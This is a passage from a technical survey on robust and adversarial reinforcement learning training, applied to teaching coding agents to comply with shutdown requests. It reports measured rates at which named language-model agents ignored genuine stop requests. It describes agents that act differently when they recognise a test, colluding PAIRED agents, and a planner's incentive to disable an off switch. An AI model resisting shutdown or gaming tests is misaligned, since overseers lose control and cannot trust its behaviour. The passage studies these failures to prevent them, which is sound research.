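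The two adversarial methods need an estimate of regret. A practical estimator subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. An "oracle" estimator calculates the best possible return exactly with a graph algorithm, which is feasible only because the mazes are simple.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Separating levels that domain randomization needed |
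|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Also collect keys for their own sake | About 10% |

In most cases, the adversarial methods generalized correctly with lower shares of separating levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them did so when 1% of levels were separating, and some did with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle estimator was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

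The agents failed because they had learned the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill. Those that did badly on separating levels still did well on non-separating ones and reached the corner or the dish efficiently.

In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization was less robust at the lowest shares than most adversarial methods, even when it trained for 1,500 million steps and they trained for 200 million. But some otherwise successful agents trained with adversaries still failed at particular cheese positions.

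If the training distribution contains no separating levels, PLR⊥ can't find any, and ACCEL can't either unless its edits create them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL generalized correctly even at α = 0. An adversary must therefore be able to build the missing situation, but its designer doesn't have to know which situations matter.

### When the adversary misjudges regret

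In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than domain randomization. Picking up every key makes sense in the usual training level, which has 3 keys and 10 chests, but wastes time in separating levels, which have 10 keys and 3 chests.

With so few chests, an agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so the estimate of the best possible return is too low. As an invented example, suppose the best return in a level is 2.8, the agent averages 1.5, and its luckiest run earned 1.7. Its true regret is 1.3, but the estimator gives 0.2, so the adversary passes over a level that the agent needs. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by letting the adversary follow its mistaken estimates further.

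Other estimators also have problems. An early method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents in this system learned to collude. Another method, FARR, trains a new policy for each level to find the best return. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of compute, so when compute is limited, FARR must trade the accuracy of its estimates against the number of levels.

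In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that two common estimators of regret track the agent's success rate instead, so agents spend much of their training on levels they have already mastered. Choosing levels by true regret worked well where they could calculate it. Their alternative favors levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, and it outperformed the regret-based methods on four tasks.

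Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that this alternative does poorly in mazes where a few levels require a key to open a door. They propose an estimator that compares a run's outcome with the agent's predictions of its return, and a generator that builds each level while the agent explores it. In the key mazes, this combination outperformed every other method tested, by a wider margin in larger mazes.

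*TRACED* (2025) adds a term that measures how badly the agent predicts what happens next, and proves that a suitable weight on this term gives a tighter bound on the estimation error. Earlier guarantees held only if training converged. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that provably converges, and it outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

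Two of these refinements could backfire in shutdown training. If an agent has never complied with a certain kind of request, its success rate p is 0, so Rutherford and colleagues' method, which scores episodes by p(1 − p), would give episodes with that kind of request no priority. Mead and colleagues' estimator also gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, because the level may be unsolvable. Both rules save time in mazes, but in shutdown training they would discard the episodes where the agent most needs practice.

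Shutdown also has an advantage over mazes because the designer often knows the right response. If an episode starts when the request arrives and the correct response is to stop, the best return is the return from stopping. The adversary can then calculate regret much as the oracle estimator does, without waiting for the agent to find the right behavior.

### Why minimizing return picks impossible levels

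An adversary that minimizes return doesn't need to estimate the best return in each level. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a maximin policy can do as badly in every other level as the best policy does in the worst one. If the best attainable return in one level is 0.1, a policy that earns 0.1 in every level is maximin-optimal, whatever goal it pursues.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by changing the adversaries in PLR⊥ and ACCEL to select levels with low returns. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the buffer for most values of α, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The agents did badly even on non-separating levels. The researchers suggest that the adversary mainly found levels where the agent never earned any reward, so the agent had nothing to learn from. An adversary that maximizes regret would not favor unsolvable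 levels, because regret on them is always 0.

For a coding agent, an unsolvable level could be a bug that no code change can fix. If every policy gets a return of 0 on that level, no policy can guarantee more than 0. A maximin agent may then ignore every stop request if ignoring one also returns 0. A return of −1 for ignoring a request would rule this out, but an agent that stops on request and otherwise does nothing would still be optimal.

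### A shutdown request as a separating level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test a shutdown task, so applying their results to shutdown is an inference. The closest experiment is Cullen and colleagues' work on indifference to run length. According to Thorstad, that work used a specially designed reward instead of a regret-seeking adversary.

For the coding agent, the true goal could be "do the task, but stop when a genuine request arrives", and the proxy goal could be "finish the task". The two goals conflict only when such a request arrives before the task is finished, so those episodes are the separating levels.

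Suppose 0.5% of training episodes contain a shutdown request that conflicts with the task, returns lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε = 0.01 of the best possible. Ignoring every such request lowers average return by at most 0.005, so training on average return may produce a policy that ignores them all. If half of deployment episodes contain such a conflict and ignoring a request lowers the return by 0.8, the policy loses 0.4 on average.

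Under minimax regret, the adversary can choose an episode where the request is certain to arrive. A policy that always ignores it has a regret of 0.8, 80 times the tolerance of 0.01. To stay within the tolerance, the agent can ignore at most 0.01/0.8 = 1.25% of such requests. If ignoring a request adds only 0.05 to regret, the limit rises to 20%, so the reward still has to penalize each ignored request heavily.

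A regret-seeking adversary also has an incentive to build imitation off states, which an adversary that minimizes return may lack. If the reward function penalizes the agent for resuming work, leaving the off state creates regret, because the agent could have avoided the penalty by staying. As before, designers should leave this penalty undiscounted, or the adversary will rank levels near the bottom when the agent takes a long time to escape.

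All of this assumes that developers can generate the conflicting episodes, that the reward in them is correct, and that the agent can tell which kind of episode it is in.

### Generating the episodes

Biyani and colleagues insert stop requests into recorded work sessions, which is a simple way to generate conflicts for language models. With 50 sessions, six wordings and ten positions, each set of tasks gives 3,000 cases per model. They built these cases for testing, but an adversary could search them during training and keep those with the highest regret, as PLR⊥ does with mazes.

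The cases include the conflict between finishing a task and complying with a shutdown request. On one set of coding tasks, 14.4% of non-compliant responses gave the nearly finished task as the reason for continuing. In the recorded developer sessions, 25.8% said the task came first. But these cases begin with a fixed history, so they can't train the agent not to interfere with a shutdown request before it arrives.

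A search over recorded sessions is also limited to the wordings and situations that its designers supply. *COvolve* (2026) has language models write environments and policies as code, then sets the two against each other in a game. A system like this could invent shutdown requests that no designer listed. With Mead and colleagues' approach, which builds a level during the run, the request could arrive just after the agent completes its fix.

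Generated episodes may still be recognizable as artificial. An agent could then learn to stop only in episodes that look generated, which is another proxy goal. This goal and the true goal would lead to the same behavior in every generated episode, so none of those episodes would distinguish them. Theorem 2 wouldn't help, since its guarantee covers only the levels available to the adversary. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognize a test built from real developer conversations than one built from benchmark tasks, so realistic source material should reduce this problem.

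The order of training may also matter. Brown and Young trained some agents to reach one object, then trained them to reach another, and the agents often kept their preferences from the first stage. An agent that learns to finish tasks long before it sees a stop request might similarly keep its preference for finishing. If so, developers should introduce the conflicting episodes early. However, Brown and Young's agents were small networks in mazes, so the result may not apply to other systems.

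### Getting the reward right

The guarantee in Theorem 2 applies to whatever goal the reward expresses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on separating levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

In coding tasks, an adversary could train an agent to ignore stop requests if the reward is wrong. Suppose an automated test gives a return of 1 if the submitted fix works and 0 otherwise, even in episodes with a stop request. An agent that stops as asked then has a regret of 1, so the adversary will seek out these episodes. Under domain randomization, the mistake would affect only 0.5% of training, but the adversary could make it affect most of training. Developers therefore need to check the rewards in episodes where a stop request conflicts with the task before they train with an adversary.

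Some responses to a shutdown request are hard to score. If the request arrives while the agent is halfway through updating a database, stopping at once might corrupt the data. A reward that allows the agent to finish the update must not also reward it for finishing the task. Otherwise, the adversary will select cases where the reward is too lenient, and training on them will teach the agent to keep working.

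### Requests the agent can't tell apart

Theorem 2 also assumes the agent can tell which level it is in. Suppose genuine and planted requests look identical, and the wrong response to either reduces the agent's return by 1. Always stopping gives a regret of 1 when the request is planted, and never stopping gives a regret of 1 when it is genuine. The agent's worst-case regret is lowest if it tosses a coin to decide whether to stop, which gives an expected regret of 0.5 in both cases.

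This weakens the guarantee for other requests too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the theorem for hidden levels adds to ε the unavoidable regret in the worst levels minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If every request in deployment is clearly genuine, that difference is 0.5. With ε = 0.01, an approximate minimax-regret policy could then ignore up to 51% of the requests.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that adversarially chosen training levels can fail to teach an agent to use information it is given. In one experiment, an agent chooses among 64 levers, only one of which is correct. Some levels show the agent the answer and others hide it, with rewards ten times as large when it is hidden. The adversary trained the agent almost entirely on levels that hid the answer, where regret is high but the agent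 can only guess. The agent then did badly even when it could see the answer.

Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains in rounds:

1. Train against a regret-seeking adversary until it settles on a group of levels.
2. Fix the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise in those levels.
3. Train against a new adversary that can use only the remaining levels, and change the agent's behavior only in situations that are still open.
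4. Repeat until the adversaries have used every level, or for a fixed number of rounds.

In theory, each round keeps the regret guarantee from earlier rounds and can only improve the worst case among the remaining levels. In the lever experiment, the agent trained with ReMiDi guessed as well as the one trained with the standard method when the answer was hidden, and always chose correctly when it was visible. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to show the problem, and they say it has not been a major one in many earlier benchmarks.

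Developers can also remove the ambiguity in shutdown requests by giving the agent a way to verify who sent them. When Biyani and colleagues left out their signature check, Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of the 32 planted requests but failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine ones on the same set of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4.0% of genuine requests but stopped for most of the planted ones. With the check, an agent can respond correctly to both kinds, so training could reduce any remaining regret.

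## Can the set be chosen so that it contains deployment?

A worst-case guarantee applies to deployment only if the set contains the deployment environment. Statisticians have a standard way to build a set that probably contains an unknown environment, but this method requires data from that environment.

### What a confidence region guarantees

Grand-Clément describes an ambiguity set as the collection of kernels that are plausible given the data. Suppose a designer builds the set 𝒫 from recorded transitions and makes it large enough to contain the true kernel P⁰ with 95% probability. Let π be the policy with the highest worst-case return over 𝒫, and let z be that return. The guarantee then takes two lines to prove:

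1. Whenever P⁰ is in 𝒫, R(π, P⁰) ≥ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) = z.
2. Therefore Pr(R(π, P⁰) ≥ z) ≥ Pr(P⁰ is in 𝒫) ≥ 95%.

The same argument works for a limit on non-compliance, as in the guarantee for shields.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the usual formula for the radius. It uses the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation. With S states, A actions and n recorded transitions from a particular state and action, the radius is

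√( (2/n) × log( S × A × 2^S / η ) )

where η is the permitted chance of missing the true kernel, here 5%.

The factor 2^S appears because the L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any group of next states, and there are 2^S such groups. For a single group, the probability that the observed frequency falls short of the true probability by more than ψ/2 is at most exp(−nψ²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding up these bounds over all groups and all S × A pairs of state and action, setting the total equal to η and solving for ψ gives the formula.

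In a model with 1,000 states and 10 actions, this radius stays above 2, the largest possible L1 distance, until there are about 353 samples for every state and action. Collecting them takes about 3.5 million transitions in total, and until then the set excludes nothing.

### More training data can exclude deployment

For a single state and action with 10 possible next states, the factor S × A drops out of the formula, and the radius is about 0.45 after 100 samples and 0.045 after 10,000.

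Suppose the shutdown signal always reaches the agent in training but fails 10% of the time in deployment. This moves 0.1 of probability from "signal received" to "signal lost", so the two kernels are 0.2 apart. The set shrinks as the developers collect more training data. It contains deployment after 100 samples but excludes it from about 500 onward, so the extra data removes the protection they wanted.

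The theorem is still correct. Petrik and Russell assume that the recorded transitions come from the true kernel, and here they come from the training kernel, so the guarantee covers training. Two separate gaps lie between the estimated kernel and deployment:

distance from estimate to deployment ≤ sampling error + deployment shift

More training data shrinks the sampling error in proportion to 1/√n but doesn't reduce the deployment shift. A designer could increase the radius by a fixed allowance for the shift. With an allowance of 0.2, the radius would be about 0.65 after 100 samples and 0.245 after 10,000. But the designer can't determine from the training data whether the allowance should be 0.2 or 1.

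Research on how much data robust learning needs usually doesn't address how to choose the set. Wang and colleagues, for example, take the set's radius as given and ask how many samples from the training kernel are needed to find a nearly optimal policy for that set. More samples bring the policy closer to the optimum for the chosen set, but they don't help to choose the set.

Because n is counted separately for each state and action, the set is widest where training data is scarcest. If stop requests are rare in training, the set may allow almost anything to happen after one. Adding more stop requests to training gives the agent useful practice but also narrows the set in those states.

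A common refinement makes this worse by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. Petrik and Russell use it in their experiments to shrink the confidence regions. The set would then exclude the failing signal even after 100 samples, just as a KL ball does at any radius.

### Bayesian sets

Petrik and Russel regard confidence regions as needlessly conservative. Their earlier short paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), starts from a prior, a distribution over kernels expressing what the designer believes before seeing the data. The designer updates the prior with the data to get a posterior distribution. For each state and action, the designer then chooses the set with the smallest radius around the posterior mean that leaves out less than η/(S × A) of the posterior probability.

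A prior can give some probability to events missing from the data, but that probability shrinks quickly if the designer assumes that training and deployment share one kernel. With a uniform prior over 10 next states, 100 signals that all arrive leave about a 1 in 100,000 chance that the failure rate is 10% or more. To keep that possibility open, the designer has to model training and deployment as separate kernels and say how far apart they are likely to be.

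Russel and Petrik also show that the set doesn't have to contain the true kernel. For a valid lower bound on return, it is enough that the set includes, for each state and action, some distribution whose expected next value is at least as low as the true one. Their method, RSVF, works as follows:

1. Start with a short list of value functions.
2. Build a small set that gives a safe bound, with the required confidence, for every value function on the list.
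3. Find the best worst-case policy for that set, along with its value function.
4. If the set isn't safe for the new value function, add it to the list and repeat.

Petrik and Russell tested this on a simulated transition to five possible next states, with a target of 95% confidence. The bounds from RSVF were wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. Those from confidence regions and ordinary Bayesian sets were never wrong, so they were more cautious than the target required. In two larger problems, even RSVF was never wrong. The data in all these tests came from the same kernel that the bounds applied to, so the tests included no deployment shift.

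RSVF is a poor fit for a shutdown constraint because its guarantee covers only the return. Suppose that under the true kernel a stop request arrives 10% of the time, which lowers the agent's return. The set might omit that kernel and contain one in which a server fails more often and lowers the return by as much. The bound on return would still be valid, but the planner would check its limit on ignored requests only in models where few or no requests arrive.

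### Ranges chosen by experts

Robotics researchers often choose the set by hand, as a range for each physical quantity that might differ between training and deployment. These ranges don't shrink as data accumulate, and they can cover values that never occurred in training. But the researchers need to know which quantities will change and by how much.

Ranges can differ greatly in width. For their RobustRLlib tests, Chen and colleagues adapted settings from two earlier robotics projects. In one, the mass of each robot link varies from 0.81 to 1.17 times its normal value. In the other, which involves a different robot and task, it varies from 0.03 to 32 times. Chen and colleagues also tested some policies outside their training ranges, for instance with a contact friction of 0.1 after training on values from 0.2 to 1.1.

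A single parameter such as friction usually affects many states, so a set defined by ranges of such parameters is generally not rectangular. Developers can still train on environments sampled from it, but they can't rely on the robust Bellman equation to find the exact worst case.

### Sets with a different size in each direction

A single radius treats all changes of the same size alike, although their effects can be very different. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, blurring altered only 13% of the camera image but cut a robot policy to a third of its normal performance. A change in brightness about seven times as large barely reduced performance. An image-distance ball large enough to include that brightness change would also include much worse blurring than the test used.

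*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a simulated hopping robot. Adding 0.4 to the measured angle of the robot's torso left its total reward at about 3,580, slightly above the normal 3,550, but adding 0.4 to the torso's measured angular velocity reduced it to about 415.

Their method therefore gives each measurement its own limit, which changes from state to state. It takes a trained policy and looks for the largest set of measurement errors that would keep the loss of return within a chosen tolerance. The result estimates which errors the policy can withstand, and these may have little to do with the errors that occur in deployment. A fragile policy gets a small set even if deployment is very different from training.

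For shutdown, a tolerance on return could be misleading. If an agent loses no return when it misreads a stop message, the set can extend to messages that the agent can't recognize. A tolerance on compliance would be more useful. Developers could find how much the wording can change before compliance drops by one percentage point, then compare that limit with the messages that real operators send.

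### Tuning the radius on other environments

Some researchers find the radius by trial and error. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts at 0.01 and raises the radius until performance in the nominal environment collapses. It then adjusts a second setting, which limits how far the planner relies on its learned model outside the data, and repeats the process until robustness stops improving. A radius chosen this way depends heavily on how cautious the agent can be before its nominal performance collapses.

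Developers could instead keep some environments out of training and pick the radius that gives the best compliance there. This works only if those environments resemble the ones where the agent will be used, and the number of environments matters more than the number of episodes in each. If 1% of workplaces have a fault that blocks shutdown requests, developers need about 299 randomly chosen workplaces for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Good compliance in the held-out environments would also be evidence only about workplaces in general, while the target requires compliance in every workplace in 𝒟.

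### What a set for shutdown would have to vary

At least six things that affect compliance can differ between training and deployment. A distance between states captures some of them much better than others.

| Variable | Example of a change | What a distance between states captures |
|---|---|---|
| Request channel | A typed message replaces a button | Only channels that the model has states for |
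| Wording | An incident notice replaces "stop now" | Similar phrasing, which may not mean the same thing |
| Authority of the sender | The same words come from a planted file instead of an operator | Nothing, unless the state records who sent the request |
| Task progress | The request arrives after the fix is complete | Position in the task, which is easy to measure |
| Access to the switch | The agent can edit the script that shuts it down | Nothing, if the model has no action for editing it |
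| Signs of being tested | Real users replace simulated ones | Nothing, if the distance compares only rewards and transitions |

Biyani and colleagues found that several of these variables matter. In recorded developer sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, compared with 6.1% across all six wordings. Kimi K3 failed most often after a notice about a production incident, at 7.4% compared with 1.8% overall. Some wordings also suggest a reason to hurry. When Kimi was told that the token budget was almost used up and that it should stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

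A distance based on wording would miss much of this. It might also put "stop now" very close to "don't stop now", even though the two call for opposite responses.

Authority is harder to represent because a genuine request and a planted one can have the same wording. When Biyani and colleagues removed the agents' means of verifying requests, the failure rate of the model Fable 5 on command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23.0%. Verification does not always ensure compliance, though. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the agent had received confirmation that the request was genuine.

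Task progress is the easiest variable to measure, but its effect depends on the model and the setting. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on one set of coding tasks rose from 1.6% near the start of a session to 6.1% near the end. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. If a designer assumed that agents are most reluctant to stop when they have nearly finished, and so included only shutdown requests late in a session, the set would miss most of Qwen's failures.

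These tests block the agent's commands, so they don't cover access to the switch.

If a test and a real task have the same rewards and transitions, the bisimulation distance between them is 0, so every ball around the test contains the real task. An agent that recognizes signs of being tested could still behave differently in the two.

The set also has to include combinations of shifts. When Chen and colleagues applied several shifts at once, the two policies they tested scored less than half their normal level and did worse than under any single shift. If each of the six shutdown variables has four possible settings, there are 4,096 combinations. Changing one variable at a time from the training setting would cover only 19 of them.

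### Naming the variables or widening the set

Once developers have a list like this, they may not need an ambiguity set. They could vary each item during ordinary training, much as placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to fix the CoinRun agent. On this view, the hard part is knowing what to vary, and worst-case planning helps little with that.

A broad set can cover changes that nobody thought of. For example, if the set allows the shutdown signal to fail up to 10% of the time, it covers failures from a loose wire, a crashed program or an overloaded network, whether or not the designer considered them. This depends on all three faults leading to a state that the model already has, "signal lost".

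Enlarging an L1 ball is a poor way to cover large changes. At the company with no shutdown button, a signal that always arrived in training never arrives. Even if the model has a state for typed messages, the training and deployment kernels are at an L1 distance of 2, the maximum. A ball large enough to include this deployment allows every distribution over next states, and planning against it could make the agent lose most of its usefulness. A designer who makes the request channel an explicit variable can include a button and a typed message as two settings and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

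The argument for naming the variables is therefore stronger when deployment differs greatly from training. A ball around each named setting can add protection against small changes that nobody listed. Worst-case search is still useful once the variables are named, because it can look for the rare combinations where the agent fails, as the regret-seeking adversaries did with mazes. Environments written by language models could also suggest new variables, but only those the models happen to produce.

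No amount of training data can show that the list is complete. Deployment data can at least reveal some omissions, and it restores the coverage guarantee for the kernel it comes from, as long as that kernel stays the same. If the shutdown signal fails 10% of the time at a particular company, 29 test signals have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. Engineers can run this check before the agent starts work. Checking how the agent responds is harder, because it may recognize that it is being tested.

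## What does worst-case training cost, and what does it buy in experiments?

An ambiguity set wide enough to include the deployment environment usually also includes many environments the agent will never meet, and preparing for those lowers its ordinary performance. This loss, called conservatism, tends to grow with the length of the task because small allowances for error at each step add up.

### Small allowances over long tasks

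Suppose the coding agent has a 100-step job, and each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the whole job. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the ambiguity set lets the error rate rise to 2% at every step, the worst-case chance is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Over 10 steps, the same increase only lowers the chance from about 90% to 82%.

This can change which jobs the agent takes on. If finishing the long job is worth 1 and a short, safe job is worth 0.25, an ordinary agent chooses the long job, but a worst-case agent chooses the short one. To keep the worst-case chance of finishing the long job within a tenth of the nominal chance, the designer would have to limit the allowance to about 0.1 percentage points per step.

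A 2% error rate at every step may be realistic if the cause is a server that stays faulty. If only a few steps can go wrong, assuming that rate throughout is too pessimistic. An adversary that can double the error rate at only 5 of the 100 steps lowers the chance of finishing to about 35%, but an ordinary rectangular set can't represent that limit.

The same arithmetic applies when a shutdown ends the job. Disabling the switch then raises the agent's chance of finishing by 63 percentage points under the nominal model and by 87 in the worst case.

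### What a wider set costs a planner

In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2025), Dam, Panaganti and colleagues measured this trade-off in small games. They added ambiguity sets to Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures and storing them in a tree. Their version values each action under the worst next-state distribution near the one it has observed. They proved that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, the same rate as the ordinary method.

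In one game, a gambler starts with 5 units and tries to reach 10 by betting any whole number of units in each round. The planner assumed a 60% chance of winning each bet and used Wasserstein radii from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers varied the true chance from 20% to 80%. Planners with a small radius did better when the true chance was 60% or more, but their success rate dropped sharply below that. Planners with a large radius were more consistent and did better at poor odds. A radius of 0.5 gave reasonable results at both good and poor odds.

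The arithmetic of the game suggests that the robust planners' advantage comes from larger bets, not the smaller bets to which Dam and colleagues attribute it. At a 60% chance per bet, a gambler who bets one unit at a time reaches the goal 88% of the time, compared with 60% for one who stakes everything at once. At a 40% chance, the figures are 12% and 40%. A planner that allows for poor odds should therefore make the large bet, which would also produce the reported pattern. Worst-case planning can favor one drastic action, such as disabling an off switch at the start of a long task, over repeated exposure to a risk.

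The second game is Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. When it slips, a random move replaces the one it chose. The table shows how often two of the planners reached the goal.

| Slip rate assumed in planning | Wasserstein, true rate 0.1 | Wasserstein, true rate 0.5 | Ordinary, true rate 0.1 | Ordinary, true rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 45% | 100% | 34% |
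| 0.1 | 97% | 38% | 65% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 20% | 15% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 10% | 5% | 3% |

Assuming too much slipping greatly lowered the success rate. At a true slip rate of 0.1, the Wasserstein planner succeeded 97% of the time if it had planned for that rate, but only 28% of the time if it had planned for 0.5.

In the last column, where the true slip rate was 0.5, the ordinary planner succeeded 3% of the time with the correct model and 34% of the time with a model that had no slipping. An exhaustive search should do at least about as well with the correct model, so the search probably fell short. More random outcomes mean more branches to explore, and each planner had only 4,000 simulations. Pessimism can therefore also reduce performance by making the planning problem harder. For the same reason, the Wasserstein planner's lead over the ordinary one at matching slip rates, such as 97%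 against 65%, is weak evidence of protection against deployment shift.

### A benchmark with 273 disturbances

The RobustRLlib benchmark tests trained policies more broadly, with 17 robust methods, 6 standard methods for comparison, and 273 disturbance settings. In the main tests, Chen and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, froze the resulting policies, and ran 20 episodes per seed in each setting.

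Chen and colleagues' largest comparison covers 14 robust methods and all 6 standard ones over 220 settings. The tasks include walking robots, robot arms, mazes and vehicles. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to random behavior and 100 to a strong reference policy. They grouped the disturbances into four levels. For a hopping robot, for example, gravity is 0.9 or 1.1 times normal at the mildest level and 0.6 or 1.4 times at the most severe.

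Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe, while the scores of both groups fell. Their advantage was therefore smallest at the most severe level, where a developer would need it most. This may be partly because training didn't cover the more severe levels. For example, the domain randomization method for the hopping robot trained only on gravity between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, so every level beyond the first was outside its training range.

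Some of the advantage also comes from the learning algorithms that the robust methods build on. Chen and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of robust training by comparing each method with its base algorithm where they could.

| Type of robust method | Points above the average standard method | Points above its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
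| Online, changes the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 |

Online methods learn while interacting with an environment, while offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data. For the last two types, the gain over the base algorithm is small enough to be due to chance. The second column also leaves out several methods that have no matching base algorithm, including RFQI, which comes closest to planning over a rectangular set because it applies a worst-case Bellman update over a total variation ball. We therefore can't tell from the averages how much an ambiguity set contributes by itself.

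In tests on the hopping robot, across 44 settings that isolate different kinds of disturbance, the shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. For example, one method that trains against an adversary that distorts the agent's observations ranked first among the online methods for both distorted observations and distorted actions. It trained for about 5 million steps, versus 2 million for the standard version of its base algorithm, so some of its lead may come from the extra training.

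Domain randomization performed best under changes in the robot's physics and under delays. It beat methods that train against an adversary pushing the robot, although those methods build on different base algorithms. On this evidence, a developer can't assume that training against an adversary works better than simply varying the training conditions.

In the combined tests described earlier, even the strongest online and offline methods fell below half their normal scores. Changes in physics did the most harm on both tasks, one with a hopping robot and the other with a robot arm that pushes an object. Delays were the second most harmful disturbance for the hopping robot. They alone cut its score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot falls over when it reacts late. For the arm, the second most harmful was moving the goal, which lowered the score by about a quarter.

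### A perfect-looking policy that breaks every limit

Chen and colleagues separately tested whether a policy respects a constraint, which none of these scores measures. They used a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer. An episode counts as a success if the drawer opens by more than 30 cm, and as safe if the arm stays within a joint-strain budget. The test conditions went beyond the training ranges in 14 ways, such as a stickier handle or a longer delay.

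Two of the methods, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, use PPO and train with randomized physics. DR-PPO maximizes average return. SPiDR-PPO does too, but it is also trained with a limit on joint strain and a penalty where its models of the physics disagree about what will happen next. Both methods opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the safety budget in 84% of episodes, and DR-PPO never did.

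The DR-PPO result shows that a policy can keep its task performance almost intact under deployment shift and still break the safety limit every time. It doesn't show that robust training destroys a constraint, because DR-PPO had no safety limit in its objective. The equivalent for shutdown would be a coding agent that completes 99.6% of its tasks in unfamiliar workplaces but ignores every stop request, a failure its task scores wouldn't reveal.

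The comparison is also encouraging because the constraint did not reduce SPiDR-PPO's task success. That may not carry over to shutdown. The arm can open the drawer without straining its joints, but an agent that stops on request has to leave some tasks unfinished.

An 84% success rate would also fall far short of a 1% limit on non-compliance. Part of the gap may arise because training limits the average strain over episodes, while the 84% is the share of episodes that stay within the budget. A policy can meet the average limit and still exceed the budget in some episodes. A shutdown cost that is 1 for a run in which the agent ignores a request, and 0 otherwise, avoids this mismatch because its average is the probability of ignoring a request. The drawer results come from only three training seeds.

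On a second task, a walking humanoid, the two policies with the highest task scores lasted a full 20-second episode only about a quarter of the time when their actions were delayed. Developers choosing by task score would have picked one of these two.

### When distance doesn't measure harm

Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse, then applied eight kinds of disturbance in simulation. Under the largest change in gravity, the model kept 95% of its normal performance. The slight blur described earlier reduced its performance to a third of normal, while a far larger change in brightness barely reduced it.

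A worst-case trainer that measures distance by changes to the image would use all of the allowed change on blur. If the designer widened the set to cover the brightness change, the trainer would use the extra room for stronger blur. The policy would give up some performance to guard against extreme blur and might never train on a bright image.

The same thing can happen to stop requests. Suppose an action normally leads to a state worth 10. The adversary can move 0.05 of probability to a server failure worth 0 or to an unfamiliar stop message worth 6, both at distance 1 from the normal state. The failure lowers the agent's return by 10 per unit of distance and the message lowers it by only 4, so the adversary chooses the failure. The agent therefore never receives the message in training, even though the ambiguity set includes models that send it. The adversary would choose the message only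 if the designer placed it at a distance below 0.4 from the normal state.

Widening the set doesn't help here, because the adversary only shifts more probability to the failure. The designer could instead give stop requests a separate allowance or, as with imitation off states, have the adversary maximize non-compliance.

### Noisy safety signals and adversaries that use language

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had already found serious weaknesses in existing methods using *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than 60 tasks that can disturb what the agent observes, what it does and how the environment responds. Standard methods deteriorated quickly as noise increased, particularly if it appeared only after training. A robust method designed for changing physics also did much worse when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed fixed.

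Two of their tests are especially relevant to shutdown. One added noise to the safety cost the agent observes, which resembles a faulty flag for stop requests. The constrained method CRPO quickly got worse. A later method, PCRPO, handled the noise better and even outperformed its own noise-free results, so training with disturbances doesn't always reduce ordinary performance.

In the other test, a language model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, then chose false readings to feed to a simulated four-legged robot. Its choices hurt performance more than uniform random noise from the same range, and more frequent attacks did more damage. A language model could similarly choose the wording and timing of stop requests, although Gu and colleagues only had it alter numbers.

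### Does training need explicit pessimism?

Some researchers argue that agents should handle uncertainty without planning for the worst case. In offline learning, many methods penalize actions that the recorded data doesn't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an agent on 100 learned models that fit the data. The agent maximizes its average return across them and uses its memory to work out which model describes its current environment.

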